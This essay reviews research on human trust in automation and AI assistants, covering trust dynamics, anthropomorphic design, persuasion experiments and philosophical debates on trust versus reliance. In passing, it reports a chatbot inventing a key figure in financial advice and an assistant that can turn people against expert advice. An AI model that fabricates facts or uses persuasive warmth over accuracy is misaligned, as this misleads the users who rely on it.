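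With machines like the photocopier, small initial differences in trust can grow. An operator who trusts an automatic pump just enough to try it sees it work and trusts it more. Another who trusts it slightly less runs the pump by hand and never learns that the automation was good. Lee and See suggest that this is why people often end up using either full automation or none, and why their levels of trust differ so much.

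High trust can also reduce the evidence an operator sees. Both *Trust in automation. Part II* and John Lee's dissertation found that the more operators trusted automation, the less they watched it. An operator who rarely checks the automation will miss occasional faults, so his trust can keep growing despite them, as it probably did on the Royal Majesty.

### Reasoning, categories and feelings

These equations describe how much trust changes but not the mental processes behind the change. Lee and See distinguish three. In the *analytic* process, an operator weighs the evidence, for example by keeping a rough count of a pump's failures and estimating what another would cost. This takes effort, and even experts seldom calculate this carefully. In the *analogical* process, the operator puts the machine into a category, follows a rule or relies on what others say. People respond more slowly to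 an alarm after false alarms, but in one experiment this effect disappeared when they heard gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred. In the *affective* process, the operator feels at ease when the machine behaves as expected and uneasy when it does not.

Lee and See think that feelings influence reasoning more than the reverse. A person who feels uneasy about a machine looks for different information about it and interprets that information differently. Much of their evidence comes from a gambling experiment. Before healthy participants could say which choices were risky, they began to sweat slightly when about to make them, and to avoid them. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex could still reason but kept choosing badly. This is good evidence that emotion helps people deal with risk, but it does not test trust in machines. A closer example is a boiler operator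 whom Shoshana Zuboff interviewed after his plant installed computers. He had judged the boiler by its sounds, its smells and the colour of the fire, and he felt "uncomfortable" without them.

Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir reviewed studies of trust in automation from 2002 to 2013 and sorted the influences on trust by source. *Dispositional trust* is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which varies with culture, age, gender and personality. *Situational trust* depends on the circumstances, including workload, risk, and the person's mood and self-confidence. *Learned trust* comes from knowledge of the system and has two parts. *Initial learned trust* exists before use and draws on the system's reputation and the person's experience with similar products. *Dynamic learned trust* changes as the person watches the system perform.

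This classification helps researchers interpret changes in trust. A driver may trust her car's lane-keeping system less on an icy road with her children in the back, though she has learned nothing new about it. If a researcher measured her trust only on that day and on a sunny day a month earlier, he might wrongly conclude that the system had performed badly in between. The layers overlap, however. Jieun Lee points out that a person's disposition also affects how dependable a system seems once she is using it.

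### Errors, expectations and repair

Errors usually lower trust more than successes raise it. Yang and colleagues measured this with 75 people who had to recognise pictures they had seen earlier. On each of 40 trials, a participant chose between two pictures, received a recommendation from an automated aid, and chose again. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. The participant then learned whether the final choice was correct and rated the aid from 0 to 100. Wrong recommendations changed the ratings more than right ones did.

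Trust fell further after a wrong recommendation if the participant's final answer was also wrong, and it rose more after a correct one if the participant's initial answer, given without help, had been wrong. Yang and colleagues illustrate the first effect with a hypothetical case in which a diagnostic system wrongly tells two patients that they do not need a colonoscopy. One has the procedure anyway, and doctors remove the growths in time. The other does not have it and develops cancer. The second patient will probably lose more trust in the system, even though it made the same mistake in both cases.

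A single linear equation represents this imbalance poorly because it gives the same weight to improvements and declines in performance of equal size. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) uses a model that switches between several linear equations, so that trust can respond differently to good and bad performance.

The effect of an error also depends on what the person expected. Researchers call the gap between expectation and experience *expectation disconfirmation*. An aid that is right nine times out of ten will please someone who expected seven and disappoint someone who expected ten. Lee and See cite work by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people who expected automation to be perfect could stop using it when they found it was not. But people will rely on faulty automation if they learned about the fault beforehand. A company that oversells its product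 may therefore gain trust at first but lose more of it at the first mistake.

In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues used the term *algorithm aversion* for people's reluctance to use an algorithm even when it outperforms a person. In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasting errors often preferred a human forecaster who made worse ones. In 2019 Logg and colleagues reported the opposite, *algorithm appreciation*, in which people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two findings are compatible because Logg's participants had mostly not seen the algorithm fail. People may expect a great deal of algorithms and then judge them harshly for mistakes.

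In conversations with AI systems, people so far seem closer to algorithm appreciation than to algorithm aversion. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that participants went along with a language model 83 per cent of the time and with a human adviser 65 per cent of the time. A good track record also helped the models more than it helped the human advisers. But the human advisers were other participants and probably argued less fluently than a language model, so some of the difference may reflect persuasive skill rather than attitudes to AI.

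The simplest way for a system to repair trust is to perform well again. Trust in Lee and Moray's pump did not fully return, but Jieun Lee cites later studies in which drivers fully regained their trust in automated cars after enough driving without errors.

Explanations seem to raise trust more when they come before a failure than after it. Jieun Lee describes a study by Du and colleagues in which drivers who received information about the automation in advance trusted it more than drivers who received it afterwards, and another by Körber and colleagues in which explaining a failure did little for trust. The content of an explanation probably matters as much as its timing. In one study, a detailed description given in advance led drivers to trust an automated driving system too much, while in another, drivers told beforehand about a system's limitations trusted it less at first.

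Research on apologies began with trust between people. Kim and colleagues found in 2004 that an apology restored more trust than a denial after a failure of competence, but less after a failure of integrity. People can forgive a lack of skill because skills improve, but admitting dishonesty confirms a bad character. The value of an apology from an AI assistant is harder to judge. A colleague who apologises for a mistake will usually take more care next time. An assistant may apologise just as politely and then repeat the mistake in its next answer, so its apology can restore trust that it does not deserve.

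### Following people who use AI assistants

Much of the research on AI assistants measures trust only once, which makes it hard to tell how experience changes it. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a study of university students, found that frequent users trusted ChatGPT more and that students who felt they had a better understanding of language models trusted it less. The first finding could mean that using ChatGPT increases trust, or that people who already trust it use it more.

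*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) reports three surveys of the same 71 computer science students about GitHub Copilot, an AI system that writes and explains code. About half had never used it. The students answered the first survey at the start of an 80-minute class on Copilot, the second at the end of the class, and the third after a ten-day project in which they used Copilot to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines.

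Average trust rose over the study. Students said that Copilot's correct answers and its use of context from the rest of the program raised their trust, and that its incorrect suggestions were a main reason for trusting it less. After the project, many stressed that Copilot needs a competent programmer to check its work, so their trust had become more specific as well as higher. The class also included instructor demonstrations and a lesson on how language models work, so teaching caused part of the early rise. Programmers can also learn from experience more easily than most users, because they can run the code and see whether it works.

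Trust also seems to grow where checking is harder. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, participants in every condition rated the chatbot more competent and useful over successive sessions. They also felt closer to it and told it more about themselves, though the study could not establish whether one caused the other. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and found that they came to see AI as more reliable. Their views on when using AI was acceptable varied more, and shifted most for academic theses. That shift is better described as a change in norms than in trust, since a student may think AI would write a good thesis and still consider using it cheating.

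Some of this growth in trust may have little to do with accuracy. For *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) collected diaries, chat transcripts and interviews from 24 people who often used AI for emotional support. Their trust came partly from familiarity, which developed through the way the AI adapted to them. The AI's warm, personal language seemed to encourage this trust and make it easier to forget that they were talking to a machine. This trust resembles the faith that Rempel and colleagues saw in close relationships, but it can grow without the risks and tests that, in their account, come before faith.

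### Learning when nobody checks the answers

Jones and colleagues directly tested whether people can learn how good an assistant is just by using it. Participants answered 30 difficult questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with a language model. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded people in the fifth.

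When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the consistently right model 67 per cent of the time and the consistently wrong one 21 per cent of the time. Without this feedback, the consistently wrong model persuaded people 48 per cent of the time and the consistently right one 38 per cent, which Jones and colleagues treat as equally persuasive. With feedback, trust changed mainly by falling from a high starting point when the model turned out to be wrong.

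Participants had only five conversations, and few real assistants are wrong every time. The questions were also so hard that students in a preliminary test got only 47 per cent right with two options to choose from, so participants could seldom judge the advice themselves. Earlier studies found that people could sometimes spot a bad human adviser without feedback, for instance when the adviser was much less accurate than they were. Without feedback, people may therefore learn most about an adviser's reliability on subjects they already know, where they need the least help.

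Unlike Lee and Moray's operators, who saw the plant's output after every trial, the tenant rarely learns whether the assistant's answers were correct. If her landlord returns the deposit, the assistant may have been right about the law, or the landlord may just have wanted to avoid an argument. In Gao and Lee's model, a person who gets no information about capability drifts back towards her first impression.

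Researchers cannot tell how much people learn from experience just by asking how carefully they check. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a survey of language model users, found that some who said they verified everything also accepted the model's summaries uncritically.

Model updates make the little feedback she gets less useful. Suppose she asks ten questions a week and can check the answer to only one of them. If the company replaces the model every three months, she checks about thirteen answers from each version. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time has about a one in four chance of getting all thirteen right, so she could easily conclude that it hardly ever makes mistakes. By the time she has found its weak points, the company may have replaced it with a model that has different weak points.

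The new version usually has the same name and looks much the same, so she has no obvious reason to reassess her trust, and the inertia in Lee and Moray's equation means that her old trust would carry over. Someone who gave up on the assistant after an early mistake, like the operator who runs the pump by hand, will not find out if it has improved.

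## Trusting AI as a tool and trusting it as a person

If the tenant checks the assistant's answer with a housing adviser and finds it correct, she learns that the assistant can get housing law right, but not whether it cares about her interests or whether software can care about anyone's. Researchers who study trust in technology have had to decide which of these questions to ask users. The trusting beliefs of ability, benevolence and integrity come from research on people, and information systems researchers later drew up a parallel set for technology. It is hard to say which set suits AI assistants, because they are software but people use them by talking to them.

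### Two sets of trusting beliefs

*Trust in a specific technology* (McKnight, Carter and colleagues, 2011) gave the technology beliefs their standard form, with questionnaire scales to measure them. The definitions had appeared earlier in a conference paper, *Trust in Technology* (McKnight, Carter and Clay, 2009). *Functionality* is the belief that a technology has the features one needs. *Reliability* is the belief that it will consistently work properly. *Helpfulness* is the belief that it provides adequate and responsive help, for example through a help menu. Someone drawing up a budget in Excel may be sure that it can do the sums and will not crash, but doubt that its help pages will explain the formula she needs.

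The trust criteria for technology leave out volition. When an airline pilot chooses whether to hand the controls to a co-pilot or the autopilot, he considers whether the co-pilot is willing to take a turn, but only whether the autopilot can hold the course and warn of danger.

Some researchers thought that only something with volition could be trusted. Friedman, Kahn and Howe wrote in 2000 that "people trust people, not technology". The 2009 paper argues that trust in people is often not about goodwill. A patient facing brain surgery relies mainly on the surgeon's skill, since nearly every surgeon tries to operate well. If her belief in that skill counts as trust, a pilot's belief in his radar can count too. This argument covers only competence, and philosophers still dispute whether competence is enough for trust.

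The same paper adapts the rest of the 1998 model of initial trust to technology. *Faith in general technology*, the assumption that technologies usually work, replaces faith in humanity. Situational normality becomes comfort with a type of product, such as spreadsheets. This removes one difficulty in applying the model to AI, because a new user's general view of software is more obviously relevant to her trust in an assistant than her view of people.

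In *Do People Trust Facebook as a Technology or as a "Person"?*, Lankton and McKnight (2008) explain how the two sets correspond. Functionality matches ability because both concern what the trustee can do. Reliability matches integrity because both concern whether the trustee will do what the trustor expects. Helpfulness matches benevolence because both concern responsive help. Lankton and McKnight limit helpfulness to help functions because saying that software cares about its user would be "unwarranted personification".

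The last two pairs match only loosely. A fraudulent website that never goes down is reliable, but nobody would say it has integrity. A program could have an excellent help menu while its maker sells the user's data. In both cases, the belief about technology covers only the performance part of the belief about people, not the part about motives or principles.

### Which set fits which technology

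People can hold both kinds of belief about one product. A Facebook user may think the site is honest about privacy and also that it seldom breaks down. In Lankton and McKnight's survey of 362 users, the six beliefs were distinct from one another. Earlier studies had used one set of beliefs or the other, and both sets predicted how people responded to a technology, so researchers had no basis for choosing between them.

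Tripp, McKnight and Lankton (2011), in *Degrees of Humanness in Technology*, proposed that the choice between human and technology trust beliefs should depend on how humanlike the technology is. They measured both kinds of trust in Facebook (which they classed as high in humanness), a program that recommends products (medium) and the database software Microsoft Access (low). They expected human beliefs to influence users' responses more for the more humanlike products, and technology beliefs to influence them more for the others.

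Lankton, McKnight and Tripp (2015), in *Technology, Humanness, and Trust*, tested the idea with two technologies that users saw as differing in humanness. The set of beliefs that matched the technology affected the measured outcomes more strongly than the set that did not. So a researcher will probably learn more about database users' behaviour by asking about the software's reliability than about its benevolence. In a second study, they examined what makes a technology seem humanlike and found that the products differed in social presence (the sense that someone is there) and in how far they let people behave socially.

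This result is hard to apply to AI assistants because Facebook seems humanlike by connecting people rather than by acting like a person. In 2008, Lankton and McKnight argued that Facebook has fewer human characteristics than a recommendation program, since its users talk to each other and get no advice from Facebook itself. Three years later, Tripp and colleagues ranked Facebook above the recommendation program. Both rankings make sense, because a product can seem social in either way. An AI assistant acts like a person far more than any product in these studies does, so the finding gives some reason to expect the human beliefs to matter for it. But the finding covers only which beliefs predict users' responses, and people may act on a belief in an assistant's benevolence whether or not it is true.

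### Emotional trust and moral trust

The distinction between cognitive and emotional trust resembles the one between trust in people and trust in technology, but it separates different things. In a 2020 review, *Human Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Ella Glikson and Anita Woolley defined *cognitive trust* as trust based on a judgement of the evidence, and *emotional trust* as trust based on feelings towards the system. They linked cognitive trust to features such as reliability and transparency, and emotional trust to how humanlike the system is.

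This division concerns how a person comes to trust, whereas the two sets of beliefs concern what she believes. The categories often coincide, since people tend to judge tools by their performance and feel warmly towards people. But people can also have feelings about a tool, as Zuboff's boiler operator did about a boiler, and they can judge a person on evidence, as when an employee concludes from years of it that her mentor wishes her well.

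Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman started from the words people use about trust and found that these fall into four groups: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical (Wood, 2026, *AI, Trust, and Teaming*). The first two make up *performance trust*, and the last two make up *moral trust*. People mostly look for performance in machines, but they usually want some of both from other people. The table shows roughly how this compares with the two sets of beliefs.

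| Belief about a person | Counterpart for technology | Performance or moral trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Functionality | Performance in both cases |
| Integrity | Reliability | Moral for a person, performance for technology |
| Benevolence | Helpfulness | Closest to moral for a person, performance for technology |

All three technology beliefs are therefore about performance, and a questionnaire that uses only them does not measure moral trust. Wood argues that moral trust can matter for machines too. A weapons system might find and hit enemy vehicles capably and reliably without checking for civilians nearby. Another might strike less reliably because its designers built in safeguards against killing civilians. A single trust score would hide this difference. Someone has to decide that a weapons system must check for civilians, and that is a moral judgement about what the system is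 for, even if the check is seen as just another function that the first system lacks.

*Capable but Amoral?* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022) found the same division when comparing human and AI experts on ethical decisions. Participants considered the human experts more morally trustworthy and the AI experts more capable.

### Social responses to computers

Participants who say that a machine is amoral may still treat it like a person. Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues showed this in experiments in the 1990s, using computers that could not hold a conversation. In one experiment, people rated a computer that had tutored them, answering the questions on either that computer or a different one. Those who answered on the same computer gave it higher ratings, as though they were sparing its feelings.

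*treating things like people*, a blog essay, describes another of these experiments, in which the computer disclosed something about itself before asking users to do the same. It told them that it sometimes crashed at inconvenient moments for no apparent reason, then asked what they felt most guilty about. The researchers concluded that people apply the habits they use with other people to computers without thinking about it. They designed experiments to rule out the possibilities that people secretly believed computers have feelings, were responding to an imagined programmer, or were doing what they thought the experimenter wanted.

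The effect extends to judgements of quality. Nass and Youngme Moon described how viewers rated programmes more highly on a television set that showed only news than on one that showed programmes of all kinds, as though the set were a specialist. But people do not respond to computers and humans identically. When Rilling and colleagues scanned people's brains during a cooperation game, a cooperative human activated regions in the orbitofrontal cortex and the striatum, while a cooperative computer activated the orbitofrontal region but not the striatal one.

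*The dynamics of trust* (Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, 2000) provides more direct evidence about trust than politeness to a computer does. In its plant experiments, operators could hand a pump to a controller, which the researchers described to some operators as a colleague and to others as automation. Trust was related to delegation in the same way under both descriptions, though more weakly with the supposed colleague. Operators were also more likely to hand the supposed colleague the pump if they thought he would consider them untrustworthy.

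Lewandowsky and colleagues suggest that operators feel responsible for whatever a machine does, but feel that they share responsibility with a colleague. Since the controller was the same in both cases, its description alone must have caused the difference. The result also limits the claim that people treat computers as people, because operators who knew they had a machine did not act on what it might think of them. AI assistants may be an intermediate case, because users know that the assistant is software, but its polite replies might still make them care how they come across.

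*An Empirical Study Exploring Difference in Trust* found that participants who made several critical decisions with an intelligent system trusted it more if they thought it was human. They were more likely to think it was a machine if it required strict syntax, replied very fast, sounded unnatural or was always available. The study was exploratory, and participants may have thought the system was human because they already trusted it. Today's assistants accept ordinary language and sound natural, but they are still fast and always available.

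### Warmth, tailoring and humanlike design

If people trust AI assistants the way they trust other people, they should trust a friendlier or more humanlike assistant more. Three recent experiments tested this with real conversations. In one, warmth raised trust, but much less than competence did. In the other two, making the assistant friendlier or more humanlike did not significantly increase trust overall.

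In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) prompted a chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of warmth and competence, and 58 people, mostly students, chatted with every combination. On a seven-point scale, trust was 2.3 points higher at maximal than at minimal competence, but only 0.6 points higher at maximal than at minimal warmth. Warmth raised ratings of how human the chatbot seemed by 1.3 points, while competence had no significant effect on them.

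The size of the competence effect depends on how bad the minimal version was, and that version was deliberately incompetent, unlike any chatbot on sale. The warmth finding is more useful. Nearly all of warmth's effect on trust came between the minimal and medium levels, with no significant gain beyond that. Making an already friendly assistant friendlier therefore seems to add little trust, though a cold one may lose some.

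*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 3,500 people in ten countries. In the first, 1,100 people talked with a chatbot for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food. Afterwards, 68 per cent rated it as humanlike and 75 per cent as conscious. But when asked an open question about what made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5 per cent mentioned consciousness. About a third mentioned the flow of the conversation, and 22.5 per cent the speed of its replies. The consciousness rating may therefore be high partly because the researchers asked about it.

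The second experiment assigned 2,400 people in six countries to chatbots with different designs. The most humanlike version had a human name, used slang and emojis, varied its speed, and was warm and curious about the user. The least humanlike had a robot icon and kept to the facts. Participants rated the most humanlike version 0.39 points more humanlike on a five-point scale and sent it more messages on average (a small effect, *d* = 0.25).

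To measure trust, the researchers used a game in which participants decided how many of up to 100 points to entrust to the chatbot, with real rewards depending on the result. People entrusted almost exactly the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions (*d* = 0.002), and the sample was large enough to rule out a difference of 0.2 or more. The researchers suggest that trust stayed the same because people did not see the humanlike chatbot as more competent. That explanation does not fit the game very well, because what matters in it, as in Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe's investment game, is whether the partner will behave fairly, which is closer to integrity or benevolence than to ability. The result is therefore evidence that a humanlike design did not increase moral trust either, at least after a few minutes of small talk.

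Results may differ between countries in ways the averages don't show. Brazilian participants said they trusted AI more after using a more humanlike chatbot, while Japanese participants said they trusted it less after using one that looked and wrote like a person but was not sociable. Each version had only about 100 users per country, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory. Even so, the comparisons make it risky to generalise from American students, who made up much of Kadambi and colleagues' sample.

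Unlike the two studies above, *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) had people weigh a chatbot's advice against someone else's. Its 407 participants in Britain read that a panel of experts had recommended setting aside money for the risks of a planned flood barrier in a fictional city. They decided whether to approve the money and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and participants answered again.

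The assistant used the same arguments with everyone but varied its style. In the warm style, it praised the participant's questions and added emojis. In the tailored style, it referred to the participant's job, studies or hobbies and drew analogies from them. Some participants got both styles, and some got neither.

The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Adding only warmth or only tailoring reduced the drop it caused in people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points. Adding both reduced the drop by 3.6 points, which could be chance. Yazan and colleagues suggest that personal references suit a friendly assistant but seem out of place in a neutral one, though they did not test this. Neither warmth nor tailoring significantly changed how competent people thought the assistant was or how comfortable they felt relying on it.

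Style made no detectable difference to decisions either. In every group, between 54 and 60 per cent of those who had first approved the money changed their minds after talking to the assistant, while only 9.5 per cent of those who had first rejected it moved the other way. This shows that a chatbot with no personal touch can turn people against expert advice. It does not show that people relied on the assistant too much, because the task had no right answer. The stakes were also imaginary, and people might defend a decision about their own money more stubbornly.

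People who trusted the assistant's competence more were more likely to follow it. Emotional trust had no significant link to decisions and was associated with smaller losses of confidence in the experts. This last result is hard to interpret because the two kinds of trust were strongly correlated, which can make a statistical model misleadingly show them as having opposite effects. The researchers also measured trust after the decision, so some participants may have reported trusting the assistant because they had just followed it.

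These results are easier to reconcile if ordinary assistants are already about as warm as most users want. Participants rated even Yazan and colleagues' neutral assistants 4.5 out of 7 for warmth, and making the assistants friendlier did not measurably increase trust. Volpato and colleagues found that people who had used AI for emotional support for some time trusted it partly out of familiarity, but none of the experiments lasted long enough to test that kind of trust.

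### What benevolence could mean for an AI assistant

Some users speak of AI assistants as if the assistants cared about them. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed and observed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Sheilagh, a musician early in her career, told them, "It feels like the AI is invested in my growth." Taken literally, her remark would credit the assistant with benevolence in Mayer and colleagues' sense, which is the personification that Lankton and McKnight warned against.

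The technology set has no good substitute. Defining helpfulness by a help menu made sense for a spreadsheet, where getting help is separate from doing the work. An AI assistant mostly provides help, so asking whether it is helpful is nearly the same as asking whether it functions well. Neither question covers what Sheilagh described.

She might instead be talking about the company that made the assistant. A company can have intentions, and its designers may want users to do well. But the company does not know Sheilagh, and it earns more if she keeps coming back. Encouragement that brings her back would benefit the company whether or not it helped her music, so it is poor evidence that the company wishes her well for reasons other than profit.

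Researchers could also define benevolence by behaviour, so that an assistant is benevolent if it does what a well-meaning adviser would do, whatever is going on inside it. To test this, they would need cases where what is good for the user differs from what she would like to hear. The tenant would like to hear that she has a strong case, but if her landlord was entitled to keep the deposit, a good adviser would tell her so before she spent money on a claim. Praise and emojis are useless as evidence of benevolence because an assistant can produce them for everyone, and training a model to sound warm may make it less accurate.

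The behavioural reading of benevolence leaves out some of what makes it valuable between people. An employee who knows that her mentor cares about her can expect him to look after her interests in situations neither of them foresaw. An AI assistant's record of good behaviour supports that expectation only in situations similar to those in the record.

When users say an assistant cares, they may partly mean that it seems to understand their situation. In another part of their experiment, Kadambi and colleagues had 57 people talk to chatbots that varied in empathy. Prompting the chatbot to recognise what the user was thinking and feeling raised trust by about half a point out of seven. Prompting it to share the user's feelings had no effect on trust, though it made the chatbot seem more human. An assistant can understand a problem well or badly, so users have better grounds for trusting it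 for its understanding than for its apparent sympathy.

Finally, Sheilagh's remark may describe how she feels. She found the assistant's reassurance valuable, and she can be right about that even if nothing in the assistant cares about her. But she would be mistaken to treat that feeling as a reason to believe its advice about a recording contract.

Many people use assistants without believing that they have any goodwill, or even that they are very reliable. Sal, an American medical student in the same study, asked a chatbot for investment advice and found out late in the conversation that it had invented a key figure. He kept using it, explaining, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." Beacock and colleagues conclude that AI's accuracy often influences people's use of it less than the feeling that it lets them do more. They studied only people who already used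 chatbots every day, so their sample would have excluded anyone who had given up after a mistake like the one Sal described.

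## Whether AI can be trusted or only relied on

Many philosophers would agree with Sal, the medical student, that he used his chatbot without trusting it. They would say he only relied on it, and some hold that nobody can trust software. That view conflicts with Lee and See's definition, under which an operator can trust a pump.

The philosophers argue that trusting someone means relying on them with an added expectation about their goodwill or commitments. This expectation exposes the trustor to betrayal, whereas someone who merely relies risks only disappointment. On this view, AI systems cannot betray anyone because they have no goodwill and make no commitments, so people can rely on them but cannot trust them, or are at least mistaken if they do.

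### What trust adds to reliance

*Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) adopts Richard Holton's definition of relying on something as acting on the supposition that it will do what one needs. A person can do this without believing that it will, because nothing better is available, as the physician on night duty did with her AI scan reader.

The best-known example of reliance without trust comes from Annette Baier's 1986 article *Trust and Antitrust*. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock, though he had never agreed to keep time for them. Baier wrote that if he had slept in one day, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them.

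*Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) compares two cases. Stan, a thief, has watched Jane leave her house at nine every Monday, and he is relying on her to do so again so that he can burgle it. Brendan has a chronic illness, and when his pain gets worse he goes to the doctor who has looked after him for fifteen years. Both men need another person to act as expected. But Stan has no complaint against Jane if she stays at home, while Brendan could fairly feel wronged if his doctor did not bother to examine him.

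Philosophers disagree about what Brendan's attitude includes and Stan's lacks. For Baier, it is reliance on the other person's goodwill, and not just on their habits, fear or anger. Russell Hardin (2002) sets a more specific condition, which he calls encapsulated interest. The trustor must believe that the other person takes the trustor's interests into account *because* they are the trustor's. Brendan's doctor would fail this test if she treated him well only to protect her ratings.

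Holton (1994) argues that to trust someone is to treat them as a person who is responsible for what they do, and to be ready to feel betrayed if they fail. He calls this the participant stance, an idea he took from P. F. Strawson. Trust, in his view, does not require confidence. In a trust fall, people let themselves drop into the arms of a group, and Holton thinks a person can decide to trust the group before knowing whether it will catch them.

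Katherine Hawley (2014) explained trust in terms of commitments rather than motives. Trusting someone to do something means believing they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. In one of her examples, which Kelp and Simion (2024) discuss in *Trustworthy AI*, a colleague brings extra sandwiches to work every day. The others may come to rely on the sandwiches, but they can't accuse him of betrayal if he arrives without any, because he never committed to bringing them. If he had promised to bring lunch on Friday and didn't, they could. Commitments can also be implicit in a role, so Brendan's doctor has many she has never stated.

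Hawley's account can explain a case that is difficult for Baier's. As Nguyen recounts in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Onora O'Neill observed that a patient may trust a doctor simply as a professional, without expecting any goodwill. Hawley's account is also the hardest to use to argue that machines can't be trusted, because it is less obvious that a commitment that comes with a role requires a mind.

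### The case against trusting AI

Hatherley argues that medical AI fails all the familiar tests for trust. A diagnostic system has no goodwill towards patients because it has no motives. It also cannot have obligations. If it gets a diagnosis wrong and the patient dies, it makes no sense to blame the program, so people instead hold its designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital responsible. Hatherley compares trusting AI to trusting the sun to rise in the east, which one can be completely certain of even though the sun has made no commitment to do so.

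Hardin had made a similar point about machines. He wrote that he would not trust a "fully programmed automaton", even one programmed to discover and try to serve his interests, though he might rely on it heavily. This is a strong claim, because many developers of AI assistants are trying to build something close to this automaton.

Two other critics reached the same conclusion. Mark Ryan argued in 2020 that no account of genuine trust applies to AI, and that people should speak only of reliance. Thomas Metzinger belonged to the expert group that worked on the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI. *Keep Trusting* quotes him as saying in 2019 that the idea behind the guidelines was "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy.

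Hatherley thinks AI could weaken patients' relationships with their doctors. As long as AI is just another instrument, like a stethoscope, patients can trust the doctor who interprets its results. But if AI becomes better than doctors at diagnosis, doctors will have a duty to defer to it. Patients may then get better diagnoses, but they will depend on the judgement of something they cannot trust.

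Metzinger's conclusion is too broad, because even if trust requires a will, it does not follow that only humans can have one. Karen Jones also based trust on goodwill, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes her as allowing trust in any agents, "natural or artificial", and she counted firms and government bodies among them. The argument therefore depends on what AI systems are like. Hatherley's examples were systems that detect eye disease in images or predict hospital readmissions. An assistant that plans and carries out a long task has more of the features of agency, though this does not show that it cares about its user.

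### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

Nguyen argues that trust can involve more than reliance even when the thing trusted is not an agent. He describes a form of trust that consists in not asking questions. A climber who trusts his rope takes for granted that it will hold, and tends to resist reopening the question. He can still change his mind if he finds serious damage, but passing doubts do not make him reconsider.

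A climber can rely on a rope without trusting it. A beginner halfway up a wall is already relying on the rope to save his life, but he cannot stop worrying about it, even though he may have read that modern ropes do not break in normal use. One training method has beginners jump off repeatedly until they are bored. After enough falls, the climber stops thinking about the rope and concentrates on the climb. He relied on the rope just as much before, so his attitude must have changed, and this kind of trust can be directed at an object.

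Nguyen noticed the same change in his attitude to people after another driver hit his car head-on. He relied on other drivers and believed in their goodwill as much as before, but he could no longer drive without suspicion. If that was a loss of trust, trust in people also involves more than beliefs about their motives.

A commuter who crosses the same bridge every day trusts it in Nguyen's sense, and hardly notices he is on it. If he reads that inspectors have found cracks in it but has no other way to get to work, he will keep relying on the bridge, but he will listen for noises and no longer trust it in that sense.

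Nguyen accepts Baier's view that betrayal is a sign of trust, so he has to explain how an object could betray anyone. He argues that people make trusted objects part of their own functioning, as they do with their hands and memory, and feel something like betrayal when a part fails them. A collapsing bookshelf only annoys its owner, but a phone that starts scrolling at random provokes a sharper reaction because its owner acts and thinks through it.

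Other philosophers have argued that people can trust objects. Tallant, in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*, argues that people really do trust inanimate things. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, describes a basic form of trust that comes before the ability to form justified beliefs and can be directed at objects or one's own senses.

Unquestioning trust may be a different attitude from the trust people place in each other. If the bridge gives way, the commuter will be shocked, but he won't have the kind of complaint against it that Brendan could have against his doctor. Nguyen concedes that objects cannot betray people in precisely the way that other people can, and he offers unquestioning trust as one form of trust alongside trust in agents. Hatherley could accept all this and still deny that a patient can trust an AI system as he trusts a doctor.

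Nguyen's account identifies an attitude that matters for AI, whether or not it should be called trust. The officers of the Royal Majesty showed this attitude when they copied down GPS coordinates every hour without asking whether the receiver still had a satellite signal. *Caveat usor* (2023) applies Nguyen's account to AI and accepts that people can trust AI systems in this sense, but its title, Latin for "let the user beware", is a warning about doing so.

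### Obligations that come with a function

*Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Simion and Kelp, 2023) starts from trustworthiness instead of trust. It defines trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations, and argues that something without a mind can have obligations because having a function creates them. For example, a heart ought to beat at a normal rate, even though it has no mind.

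An artefact can get its function in two ways. It has a *design function* if its makers intended it to do something. It has an *etiological function* if things of its kind still exist partly because they did something useful in the past. Knives have both, because their makers intend them to cut and people keep making them because earlier ones cut well. Where the two conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to the etiological function.

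Simion and Kelp need this rule to deal with bad design. Suppose a company designs a cancer-detection system to crash whenever it encounters a common kind of tumour. The system does what its makers intended, but it fails an obligation that comes with being a cancer-detection system, because detecting tumours is part of the reason such systems continue to exist. Simion and Kelp also use this example to argue against extending Hawley's account to machines. If the designers' intentions were the system's commitments, the defective system would meet all of them.

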